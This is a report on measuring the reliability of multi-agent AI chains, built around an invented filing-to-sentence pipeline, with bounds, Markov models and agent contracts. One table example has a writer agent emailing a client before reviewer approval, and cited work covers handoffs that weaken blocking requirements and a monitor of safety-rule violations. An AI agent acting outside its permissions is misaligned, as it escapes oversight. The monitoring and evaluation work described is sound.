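# Chain-level metrics for multi-agent AI systems

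## Agents, handoffs and the metrics usually reported

Chain-level metrics measure how well a group of AI agents performs a task together, and in particular what happens to information as it passes from one agent to the next. They supplement the figures organisations already collect on each agent: how often it answers test questions correctly, how often calls to it fail, and how much of the time it is running. All of these figures can be good even when a run ends with a wrong answer, partly because of how people build these systems and partly because of what each figure counts.

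### Agents and the handoffs between them

Here, an AI agent is a large language model running in a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or running a calculation, and turns the outcomes back into input for the model. A single prompt that returns a single answer has no loop, so it does not count as an agent. A test score for an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and a team that replaces either one has to test again.

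A multi-agent system contains at least two agents, and one agent's actions can change what another does or knows. The link between them may be a message in plain English, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both can open. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents if each has its own context.

The rest of this report uses an invented system of four agents as its example. An investment firm wants a sentence on how a company's costs changed from the previous year. A reader agent opens the company's annual filing and extracts the costs for both years. An analyst agent computes the change, a writer agent drafts the sentence, and a reviewer agent approves the draft or sends it back.

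The orchestrator decides which agent works next and what input it gets. In the four-agent system it is a short script that runs the agents in a fixed order, but it can also be an agent itself. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager agent that turns a task into a plan, assigns work to specialist agents, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when the work stalls. The developer limits the number of rounds, stalls and restarts, and the manager decides everything else, so the steps from task to answer may differ between runs.

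A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The example has three handoffs, from reader to analyst, analyst to writer, and writer to reviewer. The word has a narrower meaning in some software. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, a handoff moves control of the conversation to a specialist agent. A manager that calls the specialist as a tool instead keeps control and writes the reply itself. Both arrangements involve handoffs in the wider sense, and the tool call involves two because the request goes to the specialist and the result comes back. The chain is all the agent steps and handoffs that lead from a task to its final output, whether they run in a line or branch.

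A trace is the ordered record of the steps, messages and tool calls in one run. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent's last message may say that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Vendors of monitoring software define "trace" differently, according to an FAQ on AI evaluation at hamel.dev. The FAQ defines it as every step across all agents, from the user's query to the final response, and studying a chain requires a record at least that complete.

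Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few had deliberately connected their internal agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Some customer-facing systems did move work through stages, typically by a discrete handoff in which the receiving agent got the full original context, which left little room for miscommunication, according to the report. In the invented system, by contrast, no agent after the reader sees the filing, and each works only from what earlier agents wrote.

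### Accuracy, error rate and availability

A component metric measures one agent, model or service in isolation. Microsoft's *Define multi-agent success metrics*, a training unit for developers, lists accuracy, latency, error rate and token consumption as the per-agent metrics. Latency measures speed, and token consumption measures the amount of text processed. Accuracy and error rate relate more directly to whether the work got done, as does availability, a standard measure for online services.

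Accuracy is the share of test items on which an agent's output matches the reference answer, a correct result that someone has established independently. If the firm tested the reader on 500 cost figures from old filings, each checked by hand beforehand, and the reader got 485 right, its accuracy would be 97%.

This proportion can estimate two different things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the items in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). The firm cares about generalized accuracy, because it will never need those 500 old figures again. A valid standard error for generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of items. Here that is about 0.76 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval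 of roughly 1.5 points either side of 97%. The interval assumes that new filings resemble the old ones.

The error rate is the share of all calls that fail because the software crashes, the call times out, or the service rejects it. For AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, for example, AWS's *AgentCore generated runtime observability data* lists error codes for invalid input, a missing resource, a lack of permission, a resource conflict, an internal server error, and two kinds of exceeded limit. None of these codes covers a well-formed reply that contains a wrong number.

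A reported error rate can depend on how the provider counts throttled requests, which the service rejects because the customer has exceeded a limit. AWS counts them separately from "total errors", which it shows as a percentage of all invocations. For another Amazon product, AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Agents using CloudWatch Metrics* also excludes them from the invocation count. If 10,000 requests arrive and the service throttles 300 and answers the rest, both products would report zero errors, although 3% of the requests got no answer. A firm that wants its error rate to cover rejected calls has to add throttled requests to the error count and, for the second product, to the invocation count as well.

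In machine learning, "error rate" commonly means the share of wrong answers, or one minus accuracy. Operations engineers sometimes count wrong answers as errors too. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, for example, includes requests that return a success code with the wrong content. From here on, error rate means failed calls divided by all calls. A wrong answer from a call that completes normally counts against accuracy instead.

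Google's *Embracing Risk* describes two measures of availability. Time-based availability is the share of a period in which the service is up, so a target of 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of downtime in a year. Request-based availability is the share of requests that succeed, so a service with 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet the same target. Google prefers the request-based measure because its services run in many places at once and some part of them is nearly always up.

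When availability is measured by requests, it is close to one minus the error rate, so a dashboard that displays both gives much the same information twice. The two measures differ in how they treat malformed requests. Google's *Service Level Objectives* notes that availability is often calculated from well-formed requests only, so a caller's own mistakes do not lower it, while AWS counts those mistakes as errors. The same chapter says that correctness, meaning whether the right answer came back, should be a concern for every system. But it says correctness is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, since it often depends more on the data in a system than on the infrastructure. That division of labour is sensible for a team that keeps servers running, but it means a firm can adopt all the usual operational measures without anyone checking whether the answers are right.

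### What the metrics record when the answer is wrong

In the invented run, the filing lists costs of 80 last year and 88 this year, a rise of 10%. The reader extracts the 80 correctly but misreads the 88 as 98. From these figures, the analyst correctly calculates a rise of (98 − 80) / 80 = 22.5%. The writer reports that costs rose by more than a fifth. The reviewer approves the draft because it matches the analyst's figure. The reviewer has no source document, so it can't check the 98.

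| Agent | Input | Output | Correct for that input? | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The filing (80 and 88) | 80 and 98 | No | Completed |
| Analyst | 80 and 98 | Rise of 22.5% | Yes | Completed |
| Writer | Rise of 22.5% | "Costs rose by more than a fifth" | Yes | Completed |
| Reviewer | The draft and the 22.5% | Approved | Yes | Completed |

In this run, nothing crashed or timed out and the service rejected none of the four calls, so the error rate is zero. Availability is 100%, whether measured by uptime or by requests served. If anything, the run slightly improves the month's error rate and availability by adding four successful calls.

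Accuracy doesn't show the error either. Three of the four agents were correct, if each is judged only on the input it received. The reader was wrong, but its reported accuracy is still 97%, because that figure comes from the 500 prepared items, which don't include this filing. Nobody at the firm has a reference answer for a filing that came out this morning, which is why the firm needs the reader.

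Suppose an employee later checks the filing by hand and adds the figure to the test set as item 501. The reader's accuracy drops from 97.0% to 96.8%, a change far smaller than its margin of uncertainty. The firm also can't get a score for the chain by multiplying or averaging the four agents' scores, because nobody tested the analyst, the writer or the reviewer on the inputs they receive from other agents.

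The firm knew from the 97% figure when it deployed the system that a reader that misses 15 figures in 500 would miss some in live use. It did not know whether any later step would catch a misread figure. In this system, no later step could do so unless the error produced a number that looked wrong even without the filing, and a 22.5% rise in costs looks plausible.

### What the standard metrics are good for

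These metrics work well for the failures they cover and cost little to run. Error rate and availability need no reference answers, so they can be measured continuously on live traffic. Breaking errors down by type also helps identify the repair. According to AWS, many server-side errors suggest an infrastructure problem, client-side errors suggest badly formed requests or missing permissions, and throttling suggests that the customer should review its quotas. If the reader began to crash on scanned filings, the firm would find out within minutes.

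Accuracy on prepared items is most useful before deployment, when a team can use it to compare two models for the same role or to detect damage from a change of model or instructions. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of regression tests, which are tasks the agent already handles and should continue to pass nearly every time. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and says that a team with such tests can evaluate a new model in days, while a team without them needs weeks. If the firm had switched the reader to a model that habitually misread 8s as 9s, testing it on the 500 old figures would very probably have revealed the problem. But a test set can only estimate how often isolated errors occur, so it would not catch a single misread figure in a new filing.

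Per-agent figures also help a team decide what to fix. Microsoft describes a fictional retailer with 14 agents, where the share of product returns that customers complete has fallen to 68%. The agent that validates returns is 88% accurate and the agent that calculates refunds is 72% accurate, so the team starts with refunds. The search began, though, with the completion rate, and no agent's own score measures that rate. It is a chain-level metric because its value depends on the whole run, or on what passes between the agents. Google reached a similar view about ordinary web services, where a monitor at the point where requests enter catches most outright failures, but only an end-to-end test can detect wrong content.

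## What component figures leave undetermined about the chain

Chains whose agents have the same accuracy figures can produce very different results, even in simple cases. The investment firm therefore can't calculate its chain's accuracy from only the figures it already has for each agent. That calculation would have saved the firm the expense of an end-to-end test, in which somebody has to work out the right sentence for every filing.

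### Multiplying the agents' accuracies

Suppose each of the four agents is right 95% of the time, and the final sentence is right only when all four are. If their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chain is right with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. This product rule is a reasonable warning against long chains, since twenty such agents would all be right only 36% of the time.

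Without independence, four agents at 95% can form a chain with any accuracy from 80% to 95%. Take 100 runs, in which each agent errs five times. At worst, no two agents err in the same run, so the 20 errors spoil 20 runs and the other 80 are right. At best, all four agents err in the same five runs, and 95 are right. For m agents with accuracies p₁ to pₘ, the same reasoning gives:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all agents right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

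The lower bound on the chain's success rate is one minus the sum of the agents' error rates, or zero if that is negative. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that both ends of the range are attainable, so nobody can narrow it without more information. They also note that the lower bound is often useless. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, it is zero.

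Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an extreme example in which a single coin toss decides the outcome of two steps, so each succeeds half the time. If both steps succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. Multiplying the two success rates gives 25% in both cases.

In practice, errors probably tend to fall in the same runs, if only because some tasks are hard for every agent. When they do, the product is too low. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes chores through text commands. For both models they tested, the product understated the true success rate in runs longer than a few steps. On chained questions, however, they found a positive correlation between step errors in only one of four conditions, and it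 was small. These experiments concern successive steps in a run, which may not behave like handoffs between separate agents.

An exact version of the rule doesn't require independence. It multiplies the reader's accuracy by the analyst's accuracy in runs where the reader was right, then by the writer's accuracy in runs where both were right, and so on. The firm doesn't have these conditional figures because it tested each agent separately.

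All of this assumes that no later agent repairs an earlier error. If repair is possible, the chain can be right more often than its worst agent, so its accuracy can exceed 95%.

### Behaviour on wrong input

A shorter chain might have one upstream and one downstream agent. The upstream agent is right 90% of the time, and so is the downstream agent when its input is correct. In 100 runs, the downstream agent gets 90 correct inputs and turns 81 of them into correct outputs. If it never repairs the 10 wrong inputs, the chain scores 81%. If it repairs 60% of them, six more runs end correctly and the chain scores 87%.

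The component tests are identical in both cases, because an ordinary test gives the agent only correct inputs. If u is the upstream accuracy, c the downstream accuracy on correct input and r the share of wrong inputs that the downstream agent repairs, then:

chain accuracy = u × c + (1 − u) × r

The tests measure u and c but not r, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With both accuracies at 90%, the chain could score anywhere from 81% to 91%. This range widens as the upstream agent gets worse. If u were 60% and c stayed at 90%, the range would be 54% to 94%, and the downstream agent's test score would help little in predicting the chain's score.

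An agent can also override a correct upstream answer with a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this case from two others, in which the agent passes on an upstream error or corrects it. A test on correct input can catch overrides, which lower c, but it contains no upstream errors for the agent to pass on or correct.

The repair rate, r, depends heavily on what the receiving agent can see. For the firm's analyst, which works without the filing, r is probably close to zero. If the firm also gave it the filing, r might rise a good deal without changing the analyst's score on its own test. A check at the end of the chain may not help much. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that, in a financial pipeline whose agents had no source documents, 58.4% of planted errors survived with a final check and 60.7% survived without one.

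Other evidence on repair is harder to interpret. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. This figure can't be used to estimate r, or to show that it is close to zero, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any run that an agent rescued.

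### Errors that coincide

Many firms add a checker because they expect two agents to make fewer mistakes than one. If a worker errs in 10% of cases, a checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves 1% of all cases wrong. That rises to 7% if the checker shares the worker's blind spots and misses 70% of the errors.

Separate tests may not distinguish these two checkers. In this example, the checker solves each case itself and objects when its answer differs from the worker's. The worker and checker are each right in 90 of 100 cases, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. The table shows two ways their errors could overlap.

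| Cases out of 100 | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 87 |
| Worker wrong, checker right: error caught | 9 | 3 |
| Worker right, checker wrong: false objection | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong: error passes | 1 | 7 |

Both agents score 90% in both columns. The checker that shares the worker's blind spots raises 6 objections instead of 18, so a manager who tracked only the number of objections might conclude that the worker had improved.

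A 70% miss rate is plausible. The agents in the right-hand column both fail in 7 of the 13 cases where either fails, or 54%, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 90.0% for two copies of the same model in a handoff. Coinciding errors make the product rule too pessimistic when every agent has to be right, but they make multiplying the error rates too optimistic when a second agent is there to catch the first one's errors. In the second design, the operator therefore gets less protection than calculated.

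The same problem affects voting. Classical results on combining predictors assume independent errors, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that language-model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways. If three workers are each right 95% of the time, their majority is wrong in 0.7% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5% when they always make the same errors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that extra copies don't help against an error that reaches all of them from the same upstream stage. If the firm ran three reviewers and took a vote, all three would compare the draft with the analyst's 22.5% and approve it.

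To find out how errors coincide, the firm has to score its agents on the same cases. With three or more agents, pairwise results don't determine how often all of them are right. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three agents are each right 60% of the time and any two are both right 46.5% of the time, so all three could be right in anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of cases. On data from a four-agent system, adding the results for every group of three to those for every pair raised the guaranteed minimum for all four being right from 24.6% to 41.2%. If the agents have already run as a chain, it is simpler to count how many runs ended correctly.

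### When every agent meets its specification

In the cases so far, the chain went wrong only if at least one agent made a mistake. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that a system can also fail when every component meets its specification. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers hadn't accounted for how the two would interact.

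The argument relies on defining failure strictly, as not doing what the requirements specify. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. By this definition, neither the legs nor the software failed, so making them more reliable would not have saved the lander.

The misread 98 was plainly the reader's mistake, but a small change to the example makes the chain fail without any agent making a mistake. Suppose the filing lists costs of 80 last year and 88 this year, and a footnote explains that last year's figure covers only nine months because the company moved the end of its accounting year. The reader correctly extracts the two cost figures, as the firm told it to. The analyst correctly calculates a rise of 10%, the writer reports it, and the reviewer confirms that the sentence matches the calculation.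 Yet average monthly costs fell from about 8.9 to 7.3, a drop of 17.5%. All four agents did what the firm asked, but the sentence is misleading. Even the 80% lower bound fails in a case like this, because it assumes that four correct steps always produce a correct answer.

If the reader had been given better instructions, the omission would count as a component failure. But the firm scored the reader against the instructions the reader had, so this doesn't help the firm predict the chain's accuracy. Blaming the instructions also places the fault in the design of the system, as Leveson does, because the firm would need to work out what each later agent needs before it could write the requirement.

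Her distinction between component failures and interaction failures is less sharp for agents than for spacecraft. An engineer could check the lander's software against its written requirements. An agent usually has a prompt in ordinary prose, and two people may disagree about whether "extract the costs" includes a footnote about the period. An agent also behaves differently between runs, so it might sometimes include the footnote without being asked. Bhardwaj and colleagues give much the same two reasons why formal methods of specifying software don't transfer directly to agents.

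Much of the writing that applies this idea to AI argues from principle. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents which are each safe may still form an unsafe system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, says only that it is "conceivable" that interactions produce behaviour that analysing each process separately would miss. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports measurements in which pipelines of language-model calls lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at the interfaces between their stages. Although this is the largest loss rather than a typical one, it is too big to ignore when predicting a chain's accuracy from its parts.

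### Absorbing Markov chains

The product rule also doesn't account for loops. When a reviewer can send work back, the number of steps, and therefore the number of accuracies to multiply, varies from run to run. An absorbing Markov chain can represent this. It is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, including absorbing states, such as success and failure, that the process never leaves.

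In one example chain, a worker's output always goes to a checker. Each round ends with the checker accepting correct work (probability 0.7), accepting wrong work (0.1) or returning the work (0.2).

| From | To worker | To checker | To accepted and right | To accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The chance of success is 0.7 in round one, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 in round two, 0.028 in round three, and so on. These chances sum to 0.7 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.875, so 87.5% of runs end with correct work.

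Matrices do the same calculation for any number of states. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between the states that are not absorbing, here the rows (0, 1) and (0.2, 0). Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum I + Q + Q² + … adds up the chances of being in each state after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, and it equals

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

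Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one state for a run that starts in a given state. N has the rows (1.25, 1.25) and (0.25, 1.25), so a run that starts with the worker visits the checker 1.25 times on average. Each visit leads to accepted, correct work with probability 0.7, so the probability that the run ends in accepted, correct work is again 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875.

The model can also estimate the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If the checker accepted wrong work with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, and returned the other 0.05 for another round, eventual success would rise to 0.7 / 0.75, or 93.3%, and the average number of rounds would rise from 1.25 to 1.33. The model can include behaviour on wrong input if it has separate states for "working from a correct figure" and "working from a wrong figure".

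Engineers used such chains to model software long before there were agents. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) observed that a program with known bugs can still be reliable for a user whose requests never run the defective parts. Reliability therefore depends on how often each component is used as well as on how reliable it is. In the Markov version, the program's modules are the states. A module that runs correctly passes control to the next one, and a module that fails sends the program to an absorbing failure state. Similarly, a reader's inability to handle scanned documents would matter a lot to a firm that receives mostly scans and hardly at all to one that receives none.

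*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) presents TraceToChain, a procedure for estimating the transition probabilities from traces. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step is a retry, then groups similar steps into states. It counts how often each state follows every other state and adds one to every count, so that a transition missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero.

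TraceToChain accepts the resulting model only if it passes two tests. The first compares it with a model in which the next state depends on the last two states, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success.

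The paper's main trial used seven simulated agent frameworks with 400 traces each, half for fitting the model and half for testing it. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the observed share by at most 5.3 percentage points. The lowest p-value in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was 0.776, far above the 0.05 at which the procedure would reject the model. However, all the traces were synthetic and came from a program that was itself an absorbing Markov chain. The trial therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover such a chain from noisy data but, as the paper acknowledges, not that real agents behave like one.

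### Does the next step depend only on the present one?

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. This is a strong assumption for agents, which usually carry a record of earlier steps in their context. Wang and colleagues define an agent run in a way that allows for this assumption to fail.

Suppose work is harder to get right once the checker has returned it. In every later round, the checker accepts correct work with probability 0.4, accepts wrong work with probability 0.4 and returns the work with probability 0.2. The probability of eventual success is then 0.7 + 0.2 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 80%, compared with 87.5% if the first-round probabilities applied in every round.

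An analyst of the traces could easily overlook this. If she pooled all the rounds, she would find that the checker accepted correct work in 64% of them, accepted wrong work in 16% and returned 20%. The model would then give a success rate of 0.64 / 0.80, which is the correct 80%. When the probabilities come from plain counts of complete runs, the model always reproduces the share of those runs that succeeded, whether or not the agents have memory. The mistake appears only when she uses the model to predict something else. For example, if the firm allowed only a single round, the model would predict that 64% of runs would succeed, but the true figure is 70%.

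So the memoryless assumption needs to be tested separately, and the choice of test matters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applied two tests to 15 sets of simulated traces in which the next state depended on the last two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the memoryless model for any of the sets, while the Akaike comparison rejected it for all 15.

*SafetyDrift* (2026), which predicts when an agent is about to violate a safety rule, reports a similar check on agent traces. A statistical test rejected the memoryless model (p < 0.001), which predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a model that used the last two states and 83.6% for one that used the last three. *SafetyDrift* still kept the memoryless model because it took little compute to run, and the model that used two states did no better at catching violations. That choice was reasonable for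 an alarm but would be harder to defend for estimating eventual success, because small errors in each step can build up over a long run.

A common remedy is to include the relevant history in the state, for instance by treating "first submission" and "resubmission" as different states. This would restore the correct answers in the example above. But the firm needs more traces for every state it adds, and it has to guess which parts of the history matter. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) instead assumes a hidden state that changes over time and affects how likely the model is to succeed at each task, so failures can cluster.

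All of these models require data on which runs succeeded. TraceToChain needs a label of success or failure on every completed trace, and the log of the review loop doesn't contain one. The log shows only that the checker accepted work in 80% of rounds and returned it in 20%. To split the 80% into 70% right and 10% wrong, the firm has to compare the accepted work with reference answers. Without that comparison, the log is compatible with any eventual success rate from zero to 100%. If the firm checked 200 accepted pieces of work by hand and found 175 of them right, it could estimate the eventual success rate at 87.5%, give or take about 4.6 percentage points, without using a Markov chain.

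## Deciding what counts as a correct chain

An employee who checks 200 accepted sentences by hand needs a rule for deciding which of them are right. She could compare each sentence with the filing, but the firm would still have to decide how to count a run that produced a true sentence even though an agent misread the filing, or a false sentence even though three of the four agents did exactly what the firm asked.

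### Five meanings of correctness

People who call a chain correct may mean any of five things:

1. The final output is true, or achieves the task.
2. Each inference follows from the input the agent had.
3. The sources support the premises, which are the claims that agents took from outside the chain.
4. Each message keeps its meaning when it passes to the next agent.
5. The agents kept to their instructions and permissions.

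The table shows five runs on a filing that lists costs of 80 last year and 88 this year. The reader's misreading of 88 as 98 violates the third condition but not the second, because the 98 is a claim about the filing, not an inference. The fifth condition covers limits on how the agents work, not whether they succeed.

| What happens | Output true? | Inferences valid? | Premises supported? | Meaning kept? | Rules kept? |
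|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader misreads 88 as 98 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The reader misreads 88 as 98 and 80 as 89.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The analyst divides the rise of 8 by 88 instead of 80, and the writer rounds 9.1% to "about a tenth" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The analyst warns that last year's figure covers nine months, and the writer omits the warning | No, misleading | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
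| The writer emails the sentence to a client before the reviewer approves it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A run can meet the last four conditions and still fail the first, as in the earlier version of the nine-month example, where no agent mentioned the footnote.

In the first run in the table, the analyst received the 98 exactly as the reader wrote it, so neither better handoffs nor a digital signature would have helped. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes handoff records that carry a code, which software computes with a key the agents never see. Checking this code can reveal whether anyone altered the 98 after the reader wrote it, but not whether the 98 is in the filing.

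### Errors that cancel

In the second run, the analyst computes (98 − 89.1) / 89.1, which is 10.0%, and the sentence is true. The errors cancel because both figures are too high by nearly the same factor. A common factor k drops out of a percentage change:

(k × 88 − k × 80) / (k × 80) = 8 / 80 = 10%

Any mistake that scales both figures equally has the same effect as misreading 80 as 89.1, and some such mistakes are more plausible. The reader might take thousands for millions, or copy both figures from a row that includes sales tax. The mistake would matter if someone used the figures for anything else. For example, if the writer also gave the rise in money, it would be 8.9 instead of 8.

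The firm should count this run as a success if it wants to estimate how often clients get a true sentence, since lucky answers will keep occurring at about the same rate if future filings resemble past ones. It should count the run as a failure if it is deciding whether to trust the reader with another task.

Language models sometimes reach right answers through unsound steps, at least in mathematics. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 131 such flaws in a small model's solutions into six types. Fifteen were errors that didn't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. A survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), cites a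 51.8% rate of invalid reasoning with correct answers on a set of olympiad-level problems.

Such rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled 237 solutions to physics questions. Among the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. But eight of the errors were in reasoning that the model was only exploring or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were in calculations that made no difference to the answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions (1.3%). In one, the model argued that a mute lowers an amplitude in a violin, but the question was about a frequency, which happens to fall too. A single model wrote each solution, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a chain of agents is right by luck.

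### How researchers assess step-by-step reasoning

Lee and Hockenmaier group the existing criteria for a reasoning step into four:

- Groundedness: the step is true according to the question and any documents supplied with it. A step that gives a musician's birthplace as Chicago is ungrounded if the document gives New York.
- Validity: the step contains no error. In factual tasks, this usually means that earlier steps entail it or at least don't contradict it. In mathematics, it means that the calculation is correct.
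- Coherence: earlier steps have supplied what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
- Utility, or usefulness: the step helps to reach the correct answer. Researchers measure it by comparing the step with a known solution, or by estimating the chance of reaching the right answer from that point.

A step can be valid without being coherent. If someone deletes a line from a correct proof, the next line still follows from the premises, but a reader can't see how. Coherence is also the most subjective of the four, because people disagree about which steps are too obvious to write down.

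*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It treats faithfulness as a separate property, which a trace has when its written steps reflect the information the model relied on. One test of faithfulness is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) scores logical validity, support from evidence, whether the reasoning considers competing explanations, and whether it uses the right kind of evidence for a causal question. For instance, an observed correlation can't by itself establish what an intervention would do.

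A chain can score highly on one criterion and fail another. *TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of an argument, and it lists a wrong premise carried through valid steps among the cases that score highly despite a wrong answer. The misread 98 is one such case. Judges can also be better at checking one criterion than another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for models that had assessed the same reasoning for both groundedness and validity, and found only a weak correlation between the models' scores on the two. The firm therefore shouldn't assume that a judge that is good at checking calculations can also check figures against a filing well.

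### When the steps belong to different agents

These criteria were mostly developed for one model that writes every step and sees the question throughout. In a chain, the same step may pass or fail depending on whose information the judge uses. The analyst's 98 is grounded in the reader's message, which is all the analyst has, but not in the filing. The firm needs to check the figure against the message to learn whether the analyst did its job, and against the filing to learn whether the figure is true.

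Coherence has the same problem. Suppose the reader sees the nine-month footnote but doesn't pass it on. A judge who reads the whole trace could blame the analyst for ignoring the footnote, which the analyst never saw. To assess the analyst fairly, the judge has to know what was in the analyst's context at that moment. A step's usefulness also depends on other agents, because a note from the reader about the footnote improves the final sentence only if the analyst passes it on and the writer uses it.

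Whether meaning is preserved is a separate question, because each agent works from another agent's rewording instead of the original steps. A rewording can keep the facts but lose the requirement. "Do not compare these years without adjusting for length" and "last year's figure covers nine months" contain much the same information, but only the first is an instruction. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that should have stopped the next agent from acting. They confirmed that the earlier agent had spotted the problem, held permissions fixed, and varied only the handoff. The requirement stopped working as a block in 76.7% of cases when the handoff deferred ownership of the problem, and in 97.2% when the message went through several rounds of compression. The researchers supplied the handoffs, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary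 agents weaken a requirement, but they do show that a score based only on facts can miss the loss.

### Contracts between agents

An assume-guarantee contract makes these expectations explicit by stating what an agent needs, called the assumption (A), and what it promises if that need is met, called the guarantee (G). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and it guarantees that it will stay within the authorised limit.

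Formally, A and G are sets of possible behaviours. An agent satisfies its contract if everything it can do lies in the set

G ∪ Ā

where Ā contains the behaviours in which the assumption is false. In other words, the agent must keep its promise whenever it gets what it needs. Two agents in a row fit together, or compose, if the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption:

G₁ ⇒ A₂

If the first agent's assumption holds and both agents satisfy their contracts, the second agent's promise also holds. When an agent receives input from several others, their promises must together imply its assumption.

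Here is a first attempt at contracts for two handoffs in the investment firm's chain:

| Handoff | The sender promises | The receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to analyst | Total costs for this year and last year exactly as filed, with the page and row of each | Both figures exactly as filed, for periods of equal length |
| Analyst to writer | The percentage change in the company's costs between periods of equal length, and every warning the analyst received | The correct percentage change between periods of equal length, and any warning the sentence must include |

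The second handoff composes, but the first doesn't. The reader promises accurate figures, but these may cover unequal periods, and the analyst needs equal ones. Someone at the firm could notice this by comparing the two cells, before any run goes wrong. To close the gap, the reader could promise to state the length of each period. The analyst would then need only the lengths, and would promise to compare average monthly costs when they differ. For the nine-month filing, it would report a fall of 17.5% instead of a rise of 10%.

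Some published contracts are too loose to reveal such gaps. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines a contract as a role's name, required inputs and required outputs. If the firm's contract required only that the reader produce two cost figures, 80 and 98 would satisfy it.

### What an agent owes when its input is wrong

Under the stricter contract in the table, the reader broke its guarantee when it sent 98. The analyst's guarantee applied only if it received accurate figures, and it never did, so the analyst did not break its contract. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, records a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. This would stop the firm from blaming the analyst for the reader's mistake.

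But by the formal definition, an agent whose assumption fails can do anything without breaking its contract, so such a contract doesn't constrain the repair rate, r, from the two-agent example. The firm could add a promise about bad input, such as that the analyst stops and reports the problem if a figure or a period length is missing. The firm can't usefully ask the analyst to stop when a figure differs from the filing, because the analyst can't see the filing.

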